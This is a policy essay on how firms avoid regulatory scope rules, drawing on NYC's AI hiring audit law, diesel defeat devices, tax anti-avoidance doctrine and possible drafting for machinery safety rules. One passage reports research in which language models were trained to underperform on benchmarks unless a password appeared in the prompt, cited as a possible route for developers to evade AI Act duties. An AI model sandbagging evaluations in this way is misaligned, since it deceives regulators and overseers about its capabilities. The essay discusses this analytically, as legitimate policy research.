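Companies decide for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

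Suppose an employer weights a software score at 40%, an interview at 30% and experience at 30%. The law applies, but it would stop applying if the employer changed the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for experience, and never used the score to overrule anything. The software would be the same, and most candidates would get the same result.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They found that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

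These numbers don't establish mass disobedience. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, or may use one and have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't find it. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

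Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. That is too few replies to generalise from, and the sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere, so the law did change its practice there. Another published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

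Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and read the public comments on the city's final rules. Civil society groups warned that the phrase "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the city did. Interviewees said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

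The published results were also suspiciously good. The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 30% of women and 40% of men are selected, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools, perhaps most, would fail. Auditors make their living from audits, so they may exaggerate the need for them. But several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

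Another explanation requires no bad faith. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance seems to tell auditors to merge data from different positions, and even different employers. In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software passes 50 men and 25 women for the first job, and 25 men and 50 women for the second. Each job has a ratio of 0.5, but the merged data give a ratio of 1.0, which an employer can report while following the official example.

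The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Enforcement depended on complaints, yet 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

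The 17 potential problems were all at companies that had published something, so we can't tell from them how many employers that published nothing should have complied. But the department missed most of the potential problems in documents on public websites, so it was unlikely to catch employers that had published nothing.

### Which definitions invite avoidance

The accounting and hiring cases share several weaknesses that a scope rule for safety components can also have. The table gives a rough judgement of how exposed two kinds of definition are to them: guarantee-based definitions, which cover a component only if it ensures a safety result, and purpose-based tests like the one in the AI Act.

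| Weakness | Guarantee-based definition | Purpose-based test |
|---|---|---|
| The company classifies its own product | High: the maker holds the evidence and decides what to test | High: the maker writes the description |
| A statement of purpose decides the result | Low: the evidence decides | High: a new brochure may be enough |
| A small change crosses a sharp line | High if the rule sets a failure rate, otherwise low | Usually low |
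| Avoidance is hard to detect | High: a test that nobody ran leaves no results | Medium: outsiders can see sales material and demonstrations |

The guarantee-based definition is harder to evade by relabeling, because calling B a productivity tool doesn't change how well it works. But to bring the camera under the rules, the regulator would have to prove that the camera works, probably with less data than the maker has.

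Avoiding the rule is also easier under a guarantee-based definition, because the maker of B only has to leave its reliability unproven. Under a purpose-based test, the maker has to stop advertising the camera as protection and may lose customers who want protection. The loss may be small, since a buyer can watch the robot slow down near people and conclude that the camera protects them.

*Null Compliance* recommends tying New York's law to the purpose of the system, but the definition it proposes depends on what the system produces, not on the provider's stated purpose. It would cover any system that turns data about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, "regardless of how the employer claims it is used". An equivalent rule for machinery would cover any system that detects people and changes how the robot moves. That would include both components B and C, regardless of how they were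 described in their brochures.

### The incentive not to test

A guarantee-based definition can also give a manufacturer a reason to avoid finding out how well its product works. Suppose the maker of B could pay for the 3,000 trials needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If the camera passes, the results are evidence that it ensures a safety function, which could bring it under the strict rules. If it fails, an injured worker's lawyer could use the results.

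Other pressures favor testing. Without evidence, a machine builder can't give the camera any risk-reduction credit, so the builder has to buy a verified scanner as well and may decide it doesn't need the camera. Safety certification is a selling point for SICK's safeVisionary2. The incentive not to test should therefore be strongest where nobody needs the credit, as with component C or an optional camera on a wheel loader.

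Hiring provides some evidence of a similar incentive. *Null Compliance* argues that employers have good reason to remain ignorant, because the maximum fine under Local Law 144 is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination case could cost much more. The auditors' accounts of unpublished audits only partly fit this argument, since those clients did test their tools but kept the results private. One employer also took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York. These employers faced a risk of lawsuits, and a good audit result wouldn't have brought their tools within the law's scope, whereas a good test result might bring component B within the scope of the safety rules.

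The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, are a closer parallel. The developer of a model with "high-impact capabilities" has extra duties, and benchmark scores are one way to identify such a model. Yew and colleagues expect some developers to avoid these duties by choosing benchmarks on which their models look unimpressive, or by training models to underperform. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models did on a benchmark. The experiment shows that a developer could train a model to underperform, but not that any developer has done so to avoid regulation.

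Applying either case to safety components is an inference. As with relabelling, proof would probably have to come from internal emails, such as one advising against a trial because passing it would lead to an outside check. A maker of safety cameras could avoid the rule without a password or any other trick. It could leave night shifts and crouching workers out of its test plan, then truthfully tell the regulator that nobody knows whether the camera is reliable.

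## Substance over form and other anti-avoidance doctrines

The argument that an untested camera falls outside a rule about components that "ensure" a safety function resembles one that taxpayers have long made when their arrangements fit the words of a favourable rule. Courts and legislatures have developed several doctrines in response. These don't apply directly to a robot cell, but they show what a court must find before it can reject a convenient reading or look past a label.

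### Gregory and the Duke of Westminster

The leading US case is the Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory was the sole owner of a company that held 1,000 shares in another company, and wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If the company had transferred them directly to Gregory, the transfer would have been a dividend and Gregory would have owed more tax. Instead, the company moved the shares to a new company, which issued all its stock to Gregory. Within a few days the new company dissolved and gave the shares to Gregory, who sold them at once.

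The plan matched the tax statute's description of a "reorganization", but the court held that it wasn't one within the intent of the statute. The new company had done no other business, and nobody had meant it to. The court accepted that taxpayers may use lawful means to reduce or avoid their taxes. It didn't rely on Gregory's motive, because the transaction "upon its face lies outside the plain intent of the statute". In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the appeal court, the Second Circuit, had already reasoned that facts can fit the dictionary definition of every term in a statute and still fall outside what Congress meant to cover. But it also accepted that judges have less room to interpret a more detailed statute.

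British judges reached the opposite result in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster*, reported in 1936. The Duke had signed deeds promising his gardener and other servants weekly payments for seven years. He could deduct such payments, but not wages, from his taxable income. He let the servants know that he expected them to treat the payments as part of their usual pay. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed the deduction by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that people are entitled to arrange their affairs so that they owe less tax, and rejected the idea that a court could ignore the legal form of the payments in favour of their "substance".

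The Duke won because the deeds created real legal rights. The gardener could have claimed the money even after he stopped working. Calling component C a productivity tool creates no comparable rights and has no effect on when the software slows the robot. So even this case, the best one for people who rely on form, gives little help to a manufacturer whose only argument is how its own brochure describes the component.

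### From Ramsay to Hurstwood

In *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981), a company that had made a taxable gain on farmland bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. The scheme made one asset rise in value and another fall by about the same amount. The company said the gain was exempt and wanted to deduct the loss. Each step was genuine, but the House of Lords looked at the planned steps together and found that the company had lost nothing except its fees.

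In *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004), the House of Lords explained that Ramsay was ordinary purposive interpretation, in which a court works out what a provision was meant to cover and then looks realistically at the facts. Lawyers had debated for years whether it was a special rule against tax schemes. The taxpayer, a finance company, won the case. It had bought a gas pipeline for about £91 million, leased it back to the seller and claimed tax allowances for the purchase. The tax authority objected that most of the money had gone round in a circle, because the seller had to leave it on deposit as security. But the allowances depended only on whether the company had spent money on equipment for its leasing trade. It had, so what the seller did with the money didn't matter.

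In *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021), the UK Supreme Court applied the same approach to business rates, a property tax that the "owner" of an empty building must pay. The law defines the owner as the person "entitled to possession". Landlords granted short leases to shell companies with no assets, which made the shells the owners on paper. The landlords then put the shells into liquidation or dissolved them. The leases were legally valid, but the court held that the definition requires a real and practical entitlement, meaning the ability to occupy the building or let someone else do so. The shells had no such ability. This was only a preliminary ruling that let the councils' claims go ahead, but 55 similar cases depended on it.

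The Court of Appeal has since clarified how much the landlords' motive mattered. In *R (Emeraldshaw Limited) v Sheffield Magistrates’ Court* (Holgate, 2025), a company had let an empty warehouse for a nominal rent to an organisation it described as a charity, because charities can be exempt from the tax. While the charity supposedly controlled the building, the company demolished part of it and lined up commercial tenants. The company lost. According to Holgate, a person with a legal right to possession stops being the owner under *Hurstwood* only if they have no practical ability to use that right and received it only so that someone could avoid the tax.

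### Tests written against avoidance

In 2010, Congress added a general test to the US tax code, section 7701(o), for cases where the "economic substance" doctrine is relevant. A transaction passes only if, apart from federal income tax, it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it. Buying two investments that cancel each other out fails the test whatever the taxpayer's motive, and a real investment fails if the taxpayer has no substantial reason for it except the tax benefit.

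The UK's general anti-avoidance rule, in the Finance Act 2013, applies only if a tax advantage was the main purpose of an arrangement, or one of its main purposes, and the arrangement was abusive. An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", which lawyers call the double reasonableness test. A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still rule for the taxpayer if someone else could reasonably defend it. The tax authority has to prove its case and must first ask an advisory panel for an opinion.

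EU law has a court-made test for abuse, which the Court of Justice applied to value added tax in *Halifax* (2006). The Halifax bank was building call centres and could recover less than 5% of the tax on the construction, because most banking services are exempt. It routed the work through subsidiaries to recover all of the tax. The court held that an arrangement is abusive if it meets the rules' formal conditions but gives an advantage contrary to their purpose, and if objective factors show that its essential aim was to obtain that advantage. National authorities must then treat the transactions as if the abuse had not happened.

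The principle also applies outside tax. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), the same court had applied a similar test to a company that collected EU export refunds on potato products it sent to Switzerland and brought straight back.

### What a court has to find

Judges applying these doctrines combine three kinds of finding: what the provision covers (interpretation), what an arrangement really is, whatever its documents call it (recharacterisation), and why somebody set it up (motive). The table shows how each doctrine might work for three components of the robot cell if judges applied it to safety law, where the advantage sought would be lighter rules instead of lower tax.

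| Doctrine | What decides the case | B, an honestly sold but unproven camera | C, the same model sold for productivity | D, the learned motion planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gregory*; *Ramsay* as restated in 2004 | Interpretation and a realistic view of the facts | Covered, since its job is to stop the robot | Covered if workers depend on the slowing | Covered only if the cell relies on it for protection and no exclusion applies |
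| *Duke of Westminster* | The words and genuine legal rights | Depends on the literal meaning of "ensure" | Probably outside, though the label alone doesn't settle it | Outside |
| *Hurstwood* | Interpretation, practical reality and motive | No avoidance to find | Covered only if the label had no other purpose | No avoidance to find |
| Section 7701(o) | Real change and a substantial purpose | No artificial step to disregard | A new label with no real change could be disregarded | No artificial step to disregard |
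| UK general rule | Motive and abuse | No avoidance to find | Covered if lighter rules were a main purpose and nobody could reasonably defend the label | No avoidance to find |
| *Halifax* | The purpose of the rule and motive | No avoidance to find | Covered if lighter rules were the essential aim | No avoidance to find |

Suppose the maker of component B, a camera, tests it as far as its budget allows, describes the results accurately and sells it for use in stopping robots. Its lawyer then reads the scope rule and concludes that the rule doesn't cover the camera, because an unproven camera doesn't "ensure" anything. The maker hasn't rearranged its business to get this result, so a regulator who has to prove that lighter rules were the essential aim will lose. The camera is still just as dangerous as an identical one from a company that planned to get the lighter rules.

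Interpretation avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the maker's state of mind. If the rule covers components whose job is to protect people, it covers B, even without proof that B works. Recharacterisation can lead to the same result through the facts of how B is used. A maker might call B an experimental aid, but if the robot stops for people only when B signals it to, a court can find that B is the cell's protective device, again without proof that it works.

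The exact motive test matters for Component C because its maker may want both higher sales and lighter regulation. Lighter regulation could then be one of the maker's main purposes, which is enough for the motive part of the UK rule. But it might not be the essential aim, as *Halifax* requires. The maker also has a respectable commercial explanation for the productivity label, which makes an avoidance motive hard to prove.

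Component D normally falls outside the rules without anyone having arranged it, and no anti-avoidance doctrine helps with that. But suppose a robot maker relies on its planner to steer the arm around people. The Machinery Regulation's entry for embedded systems covers only systems that nobody has placed on the market independently. The robot maker could try to avoid the entry by setting up a software company with no staff or other customers and buying the planner back from it for its own robots. This closely resembles the leases in *Hurstwood*. A court could hold that a sale to the company's own creator isn't independent in any real sense, and *Halifax* would support that. The same planner from a genuine software supplier would stay outside the entry.

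### How far a court can stretch "ensures"

A court may be able to read "ensures" as "is used to provide" without rewriting the rule. In one respect, this is a smaller step than the one taken in *Hurstwood*, the landlords' case. The shell companies there had exactly the legal right that the definition described, and the court still required something more. "Ensure" can already describe a job, so a judge would only have to choose between two existing meanings.

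The word "used" causes more trouble because it makes the test depend on what the customer does. If a factory removes its laser scanner and relies on component C for protection, C "is used to provide" a safety function, even if its maker warned against this. A court would do better to read the phrase as "has the job of providing", judged by the product's design and the uses its maker could reasonably foresee. That reading is closer to "ensures", and it doesn't make the maker answer for every decision a customer takes.

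Purposive interpretation has limits, and they apply to component D. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component requires a protective purpose and generally excludes parts that the machine can't run without. A court that ignored those conditions because the planner is dangerous would be writing a new rule. The pipeline case is a warning, because the court considered the purpose of the allowances and still ruled for the finance company. The Second Circuit's remark about detailed statutes also applies, because the definition has five conditions, whereas "ensuring" is a single word.

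"Self-evolving" is an intermediate case. It could be read to cover a network that stopped learning before sale, but that stretches the ordinary meaning more than reading "ensures" as describing a component's intended function.

### The defeat-device judgment

The nearest precedent in product regulation comes from diesel cars. EU law bans "defeat devices". The definition, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GSMB Invest* (2022), covers "any element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter to adjust the emission control system, and that makes the system less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use.

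In December 2020 the court applied this definition in case C-693/18, against an unnamed carmaker that news reports identified as Volkswagen. The High Court (2026) in London later described the facts. When the car's software detected the official emissions test, it opened a valve wider, which sent more exhaust gas back into the engine and reduced the nitrogen oxides it produced. On the road the valve opened less, and some cars emitted up to 3.6 times the values recorded at approval. An expert estimated that opening the valve as wide on the road as in the test would have cut nitrogen oxides by about half but increased some other emissions by roughly 5%.

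Volkswagen argued that the definition of a defeat device should cover only technology that treats exhaust gas after the engine has produced it, according to Autocar's *Dieselgate*. The valve works earlier, so the software controlling it would have been outside the ban. The law also allows a defeat device that is needed to protect the engine from damage or accident, so Volkswagen argued that the software helped protect the engine over time, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Loses Top EU Court Case in Diesel Scandal*.

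The court rejected both arguments. It held that software can be an element of design and that the emission control system includes technology that reduces pollution while it is forming. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CLCV and Others* (2021) repeats both points. The ban covers a device that recognises the test in order to get the car approved, even if the cleaner mode sometimes switches on in ordinary driving. The exception for engine protection covers sudden damage, not the gradual ageing or clogging that occurs in every engine. Otherwise almost any maker could have used the exception, and the ban would have had little effect.

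The diesel court interpreted the definition together with the manufacturer's duty to limit emissions in normal use. A court considering machinery could likewise interpret "ensuring safety functions" together with the duty to keep control systems from causing hazards. The diesel court's strict approach to exceptions would also matter for the AI Act's exclusion of optimisation tools, since a maker shouldn't be able to use a narrow exclusion to avoid the rules generally.

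The comparison has two weaknesses. The emissions definition includes "any element of design" and "any other parameter", while the machinery entries are narrower. Software that recognises an official test is also an easy case, so it is much less useful for judging a manufacturer that built its product honestly.

### One definition, two courts

In later cases, a device could be unlawful without proof that its makers had set out to trick the test. *GSMB Invest* concerned Volkswagen software that kept the exhaust gas recirculation valve fully working only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The seller said that every maker of comparable diesel cars used such a temperature window and that the German authority had accepted it. The EU court still treated the software as a defeat device because Europeans often drive in colder weather.

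In July 2026 the High Court in London, which no longer has to follow new EU judgments, read the same words differently. The official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), says that a defeat device must sense the test and operate with the purpose of making emissions control work better during the test than on the road. Proof that a strategy made emissions control less effective outside the test was not enough without an intention to produce that difference. The court rejected most of the claims, but said that under a broader definition it would have found defeat devices in cars from every lead manufacturer.

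The judge in the Dieselgate trial had to follow the 2020 ruling but read it as covering only devices that detect the emissions test. She declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, partly because the EU judges had seen far less technical evidence and, in her view, had misunderstood the cold-start requirements for diesel cars. One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers, reports that the judgment calls the narrow reading "the only workable solution". The claimants' lawyers intend to seek permission to appeal, according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

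This split suggests that purposive interpretation may not solve the inversion. A carmaker that reduces emissions control in cold weather, for reasons unrelated to the emissions test, can break the law in the EU but comply with it in Great Britain. The London judge arrived at the intention requirement by interpreting the provision. Another court could interpret "ensuring safety functions" as requiring intention too, and the honest maker of component B might then escape the safety rules after all.

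### Uncertainty and fair notice

Manufacturers can fairly object that they need to know the rules before they build anything. If two senior courts disagree about one definition after years of argument, a small camera company can hardly be expected to predict the answer.

The law professor Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) helps to show when that uncertainty is worth accepting. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards mainly by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore costs more to write but less to apply. Suppose a detailed rule costs €1 million to write and €1,000 to apply each time, and a standard costs €100,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 100 cases. Cameras that detect people will soon be common enough to justify a clear rule,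 but robot makers rarely sell a planner to their own shell company, so a standard can cover those cases.

In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the tax scholar David Weisbach argues that a transaction a rule treats too generously may be rare at first but become common once taxpayers discover it. Legislators then have to add detail to close each gap, whereas a general anti-abuse standard can let them keep the rest of the law simpler. The claim that unproven components are exempt from safety rules could spread in the same way. Few manufacturers may rely on it today, but if one succeeded in court, others would have a reason to try it.

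In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite, who studies regulation, goes further and argues that precise rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable and little money is at stake. When the activity is complex and changing and involves large economic interests, principles can give more certainty, because well-advised companies exploit the gaps between rules. Some of the evidence comes from nursing homes, where Australian inspectors using 31 broad standards agreed with each other more consistently than American inspectors using hundreds of detailed rules. But inspectors can talk to each other and visit the same homes, which helps them develop a shared view, an advantage that courts in two countries don't have.

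A broad standard must also be possible to apply. In the diesel litigation, Renault argued that a court should judge emissions control as a whole, so that a rise in one pollutant might be acceptable if another fell. The High Court rejected this because it would turn the law into a judgment that nobody could test. A safety rule based on whether a component was "important to safety overall" would have the same fault. Whether the robot stops for people only because of this component is also a broad question, but an engineer can answer it by disconnecting the component.

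The objection is stronger when a wrong guess leads to a heavy fine. *Halifax* offers a sensible answer. The court held that a finding of abuse should lead to repayment, not a penalty, because a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. A safety authority could likewise require an independent check from now on without punishing a company for an earlier, defensible reading of the rules. US tax law is harsher, in that a taxpayer whose transaction lacks economic substance owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% without adequate disclosure, even if they show reasonable cause and good faith. That would be a bad model for a start-up trying to work out whether its frozen network is "self-evolving", though it may suit large companies buying aggressive tax schemes.

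Deciding cases one at a time is also expensive. The diesel trial ran from October to December 2025, followed by three weeks of closing arguments in March. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that it centred on 20 sample vehicles, in litigation with around 1.6 million claimants. Even then, the court found no entirely satisfactory way to isolate the effect of one software setting on emissions. Much of the expense came from measuring how well the technology worked. A court could decide much more cheaply whether component B's job is to stop a robot, because it wouldn't have to measure how often the camera succeeds.

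### Do general rules reduce avoidance?

There is less evidence on this than the number of countries with such rules would suggest. Leung, Richardson and Taylor's *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance in China* (2019) found that the rule reduced avoidance among listed companies. China introduced the rule in 2008 as part of a new corporate tax law that also cut the standard rate from 33% to 25%. A lower rate makes avoidance less profitable, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the rule.

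It is also hard to tell how much Britain's general anti-abuse rule has reduced avoidance. The tax authority's estimates of revenue lost to avoidance have fallen since the mid-2000s, but the decline started before the rule existed. Since 2004 promoters have had to disclose many tax schemes, and in 2014 the government gained the power to demand disputed tax before a case ends. Either of these measures could also have discouraged avoidance.

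Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule since 1988 and strengthened it in 2024. A transaction now counts as an avoidance transaction if tax is one of its main purposes, even if it is not the primary one, and a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit applies in many cases. Lawmakers evidently thought the old version was too weak, but they kept the rule, and nobody can count the schemes it deterred advisers from selling.

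These rules probably deter some avoidance, especially when an authority enforces them and can find out about schemes early, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much. The evidence also concerns people who set out to avoid a tax, so it can't show that a similar rule would bring honestly sold but unverifiable components under safety law.

### When a later ruling comes too late

Tax law can correct mistakes afterwards. If a court rejects a scheme five years later, the taxpayer pays the tax with interest, and the government recovers most of what it lost. But a court ruling five years later that component B needed an independent check does not help a worker the robot has already injured. Similarly, the diesel cars at the London trial were built between 2012 and 2017, and a judgment in 2026 cannot remove their emissions from the air.

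Courts don't have to be the first to decide. Under EU product law, market surveillance authorities can investigate a product, require changes or order it off the market before anyone gets hurt. A settled interpretation also affects products that no authority examines, because a robot maker whose lawyer says a shell company won't get around the rules has little reason to set one up.

An authority may never hear of a component that its maker has classified as exempt. Even if it objects, the dispute can take years while the robots keep running. Britain deals with a milder version of this problem in tax by demanding the disputed amount up front and refunding it if the taxpayer wins. The safety equivalent would be to treat component B as covered until the dispute is settled. If the manufacturer turned out to be right, it would have paid for an unnecessary check. That is a real cost for a small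 company, but it is much easier to compensate than an injury.

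## Drafting approaches compared

Courts and market surveillance authorities can correct a badly drafted scope rule, but often only after the product is on sale. Better wording could settle most cases earlier. The eight model clauses below are simplified versions of existing or possible rules. In them, "these duties" means stricter requirements, such as documented testing and an independent check before sale.

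1. Guarantee clause: "These duties apply to any component that ensures a safety function."
2. Purpose clause: "These duties apply to any component that its provider intends to perform a safety function."
3. Failure clause: "These duties apply to any component whose failure could injure someone."
4. Reliance clause: "These duties apply to any component on which people or other components in fact rely for safety."
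5. Technology clause: "These duties apply to any component that uses machine learning."
6. Presumption clause: "These duties apply to every component unless its provider shows that its failure cannot injure anyone."
7. Anti-avoidance clause, added to any of the others: "An authority must disregard any label or arrangement that would defeat the purpose of these duties."
8. Hazard clause: "The manufacturer must control every hazard it has identified with a verified function."

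The table applies the drafting approaches to the robot cell. In this example, workers enter the cell and no verified device backs up the component. "Ensures" has its strict sense, so an unproven component ensures nothing, and the anti-avoidance clause is attached to the purpose clause.

| Clause | A, light curtain | B, camera sold to stop the robot | C, same model sold for productivity | D, learned motion planner | E, energy forecaster |
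|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Purpose | Covered | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Failure | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Reliance | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Technology | Outside | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Presumption | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered until its provider shows that it can't hurt anyone |
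| Purpose plus anti-avoidance | Covered | Covered | Covered if the label would defeat the purpose of the duties | Outside | Outside |
| Hazard | Counts as protection | Doesn't count until someone verifies it | Doesn't count until someone verifies it | Creates a hazard that needs a verified control | No effect |

The failure and reliance clauses give the same results here, but they can differ. The failure clause would cover the energy-saving software in a gas boiler, because its failure could cause an explosion, but the reliance clause would not, because nobody relies on the software for protection. Adding a verified scanner that stops the robot in time would take B, C and D outside both clauses, provided the scanner deals with every hazard they can create.

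### Strengths and weaknesses

The guarantee clause makes it harder to escape the rules by relabelling a component, but it gives providers a reason not to test. The honest maker of B falls outside the rules without trying to. Not knowing whether B provides safety is a good reason to refuse it a certificate, but a poor reason to skip the check. This weakens the defence that the law shouldn't call something a safety component when nobody knows whether it provides safety.

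The purpose clause takes little work to apply, and its results are predictable. The provider knows what it is selling, an authority can read the manual, and nobody has to analyse an energy forecaster. Its main fault is that the result for C can depend on how the provider describes it. It also fails to cover D, even when everyone is honest, because the maker of a motion planner has no protective purpose to declare.

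Relabelling a component does not change whether the failure clause covers it, and D's honest misfit disappears. But the clause covers too much. Read literally, it includes the bolt that holds the gripper, the power supply and every hydraulic hose, because each can injure someone if it fails. If all of these needed an independent check, the assessors would have less time for the camera. Limiting the clause to components that control the machine helps, but most software in a robot can affect the arm in some way. The provider can usually do the failure analysis itself, though competent engineers may disagree about which failures are worth considering.

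The reliance clause describes the danger to workers most accurately but is the hardest to apply before sale. C's maker may sell the software to a hundred factories that use it in different ways, and C's status could change as workers come to depend on it. Finding out how much workers depend on it takes site visits, interviews and logs. The factory owner is in a much better position to do this work than the maker, so the clause would work better as a duty on the owner to reassess a component when people begin to depend on it.

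A technology clause is easy to apply at first, since an inspector can check whether the software contains a trained model. But it covers the harmless forecaster and leaves out conventional software that nobody understands either. It also encourages makers to switch to technologies it doesn't cover, as Yew and colleagues showed with the seed producers who got around the EU's rules on genetic modification. Such a switch can be welcome in safety law. Workers would be better off if B's maker replaced the network with a simpler program that engineers could verify, but not if it switched to an equally opaque method that the drafters hadn't thought to list.

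The hazard clause avoids arguments about components. An unverified camera can't count as the control for a hazard, so a manufacturer that lacks evidence has more work to do. But the word "identified" gives the manufacturer a reason to identify fewer hazards, much as the guarantee clause gives it a reason not to test. "Every reasonably foreseeable hazard" would be better. The clause also puts all the duties on the manufacturer, which may have no access to the planner's training data. And it amounts to a ban where nobody can build a verified control, as with pedestrian recognition in self-driving cars.

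### Who has to prove what

A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Who loses matters more for components that cannot be verified, because the evidence about them is normally inconclusive.

When a law doesn't assign the burden of proof, an authority that accuses a company of breaking a rule generally has to show that the rule applied. That assumption applies to every clause in the table except the two that place the burden on the company.

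| Clause | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | Result if nobody can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The component works | Authority | No duties |
| Purpose | The provider meant it to protect people | Authority | No duties, though documents usually settle it |
| Failure | A failure could injure someone | Authority | No duties |
| Reliance | People depend on it | Authority | No duties |
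| Technology | It uses machine learning | Authority | No duties, but the software usually settles it |
| Presumption | A failure can't injure anyone | Provider | Full duties |
| Anti-avoidance | A label or arrangement would defeat the duties | Authority | The label or arrangement stands |
| Hazard | A control works | Manufacturer | The manufacturer needs another control |

Suppose the maker of C and an authority disagree about whether a failure of C could injure workers, and nobody knows how many of the hundred factories have a laser scanner. Under the failure clause, the authority has to find a factory without one. Under the presumption clause, the maker has to show that every factory has a scanner, or that C can't run without one. The missing information therefore helps the maker under the first clause but hurts it under the second.

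A presumption works only if the provider has to assume that its component gives the worst possible output at the worst possible moment, and then show that nobody gets hurt. If showing that the component rarely fails were enough, the light curtain would have the best claim to an exemption, and the device workers depend on most would go unchecked. B's maker can meet the test without verifying the neural network, by showing that a scanner stops the robot whatever the network outputs, which is an ordinary question about sensors, brakes and distances.

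The standard of proof matters too. Taken literally, "cannot injure anyone" is impossible to meet, because even the computer that runs the energy forecaster could catch fire. A small company could meet the standard "no reasonably foreseeable failure could injure anyone" for E with a diagram showing that it has no connection to the arm.

A presumption also costs money when the component turns out to be harmless. In an invented example, a check costs €50,000 and, if the component is dangerous, prevents injuries with an average social cost of €2 million. Checking every doubtful component is worthwhile if more than 1 in 40 is dangerous (50,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.025). The share is probably well above that for cameras that stop robots and well below it for energy forecasters, so a presumption should not cover every component in the machine from the start. The calculation leaves out the loss of useful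 products that makers withdraw because they can't afford the check.

### A presumption in use

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest online platforms, already puts a burden of this kind on companies. The law presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with special duties towards users and competitors, once it meets certain thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) gives these as yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The company's service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

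A company that passes the thresholds can still argue that its service isn't an important gateway between businesses and customers. By April 2026 the Commission had received 15 such rebuttals. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and opened market investigations into five. Apple notified two services and submitted a rebuttal, and the Commission had 45 working days to decide whether the claims were sufficiently substantiated, according to its annual report on the law (European Commission, 2026). In February 2026 it decided not to designate the services, Apple Ads and Apple Maps, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*.

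The Commission accepted seven of the 15 cases, which suggests that companies with a good case can win. That figure doesn't measure how often the Commission decides correctly, and companies with weak cases may not bother to file. Some gatekeepers call the process opaque. In a 2024 case brought by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, approved how the law assigns the burden, but that judgment is under appeal.

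The DMA is also easier to apply than a machinery rule would be. It covers seven gatekeepers, and a company can look up its own turnover and user numbers, whereas there are thousands of machine builders and no single number shows whether a component is dangerous. A machinery presumption would therefore need a simple trigger, such as whether the component's output can change how the machine moves or whether it stops. That would cover A to D and exclude E without any paperwork. Providers could then try to rebut the presumption for A to D.

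Under the DMA, the Commission can also investigate and designate a service that falls below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPadOS in 2024. A machinery authority would need the same power over components that endanger people without affecting the machine's controls, such as a program that signals when workers can safely enter the danger zone.

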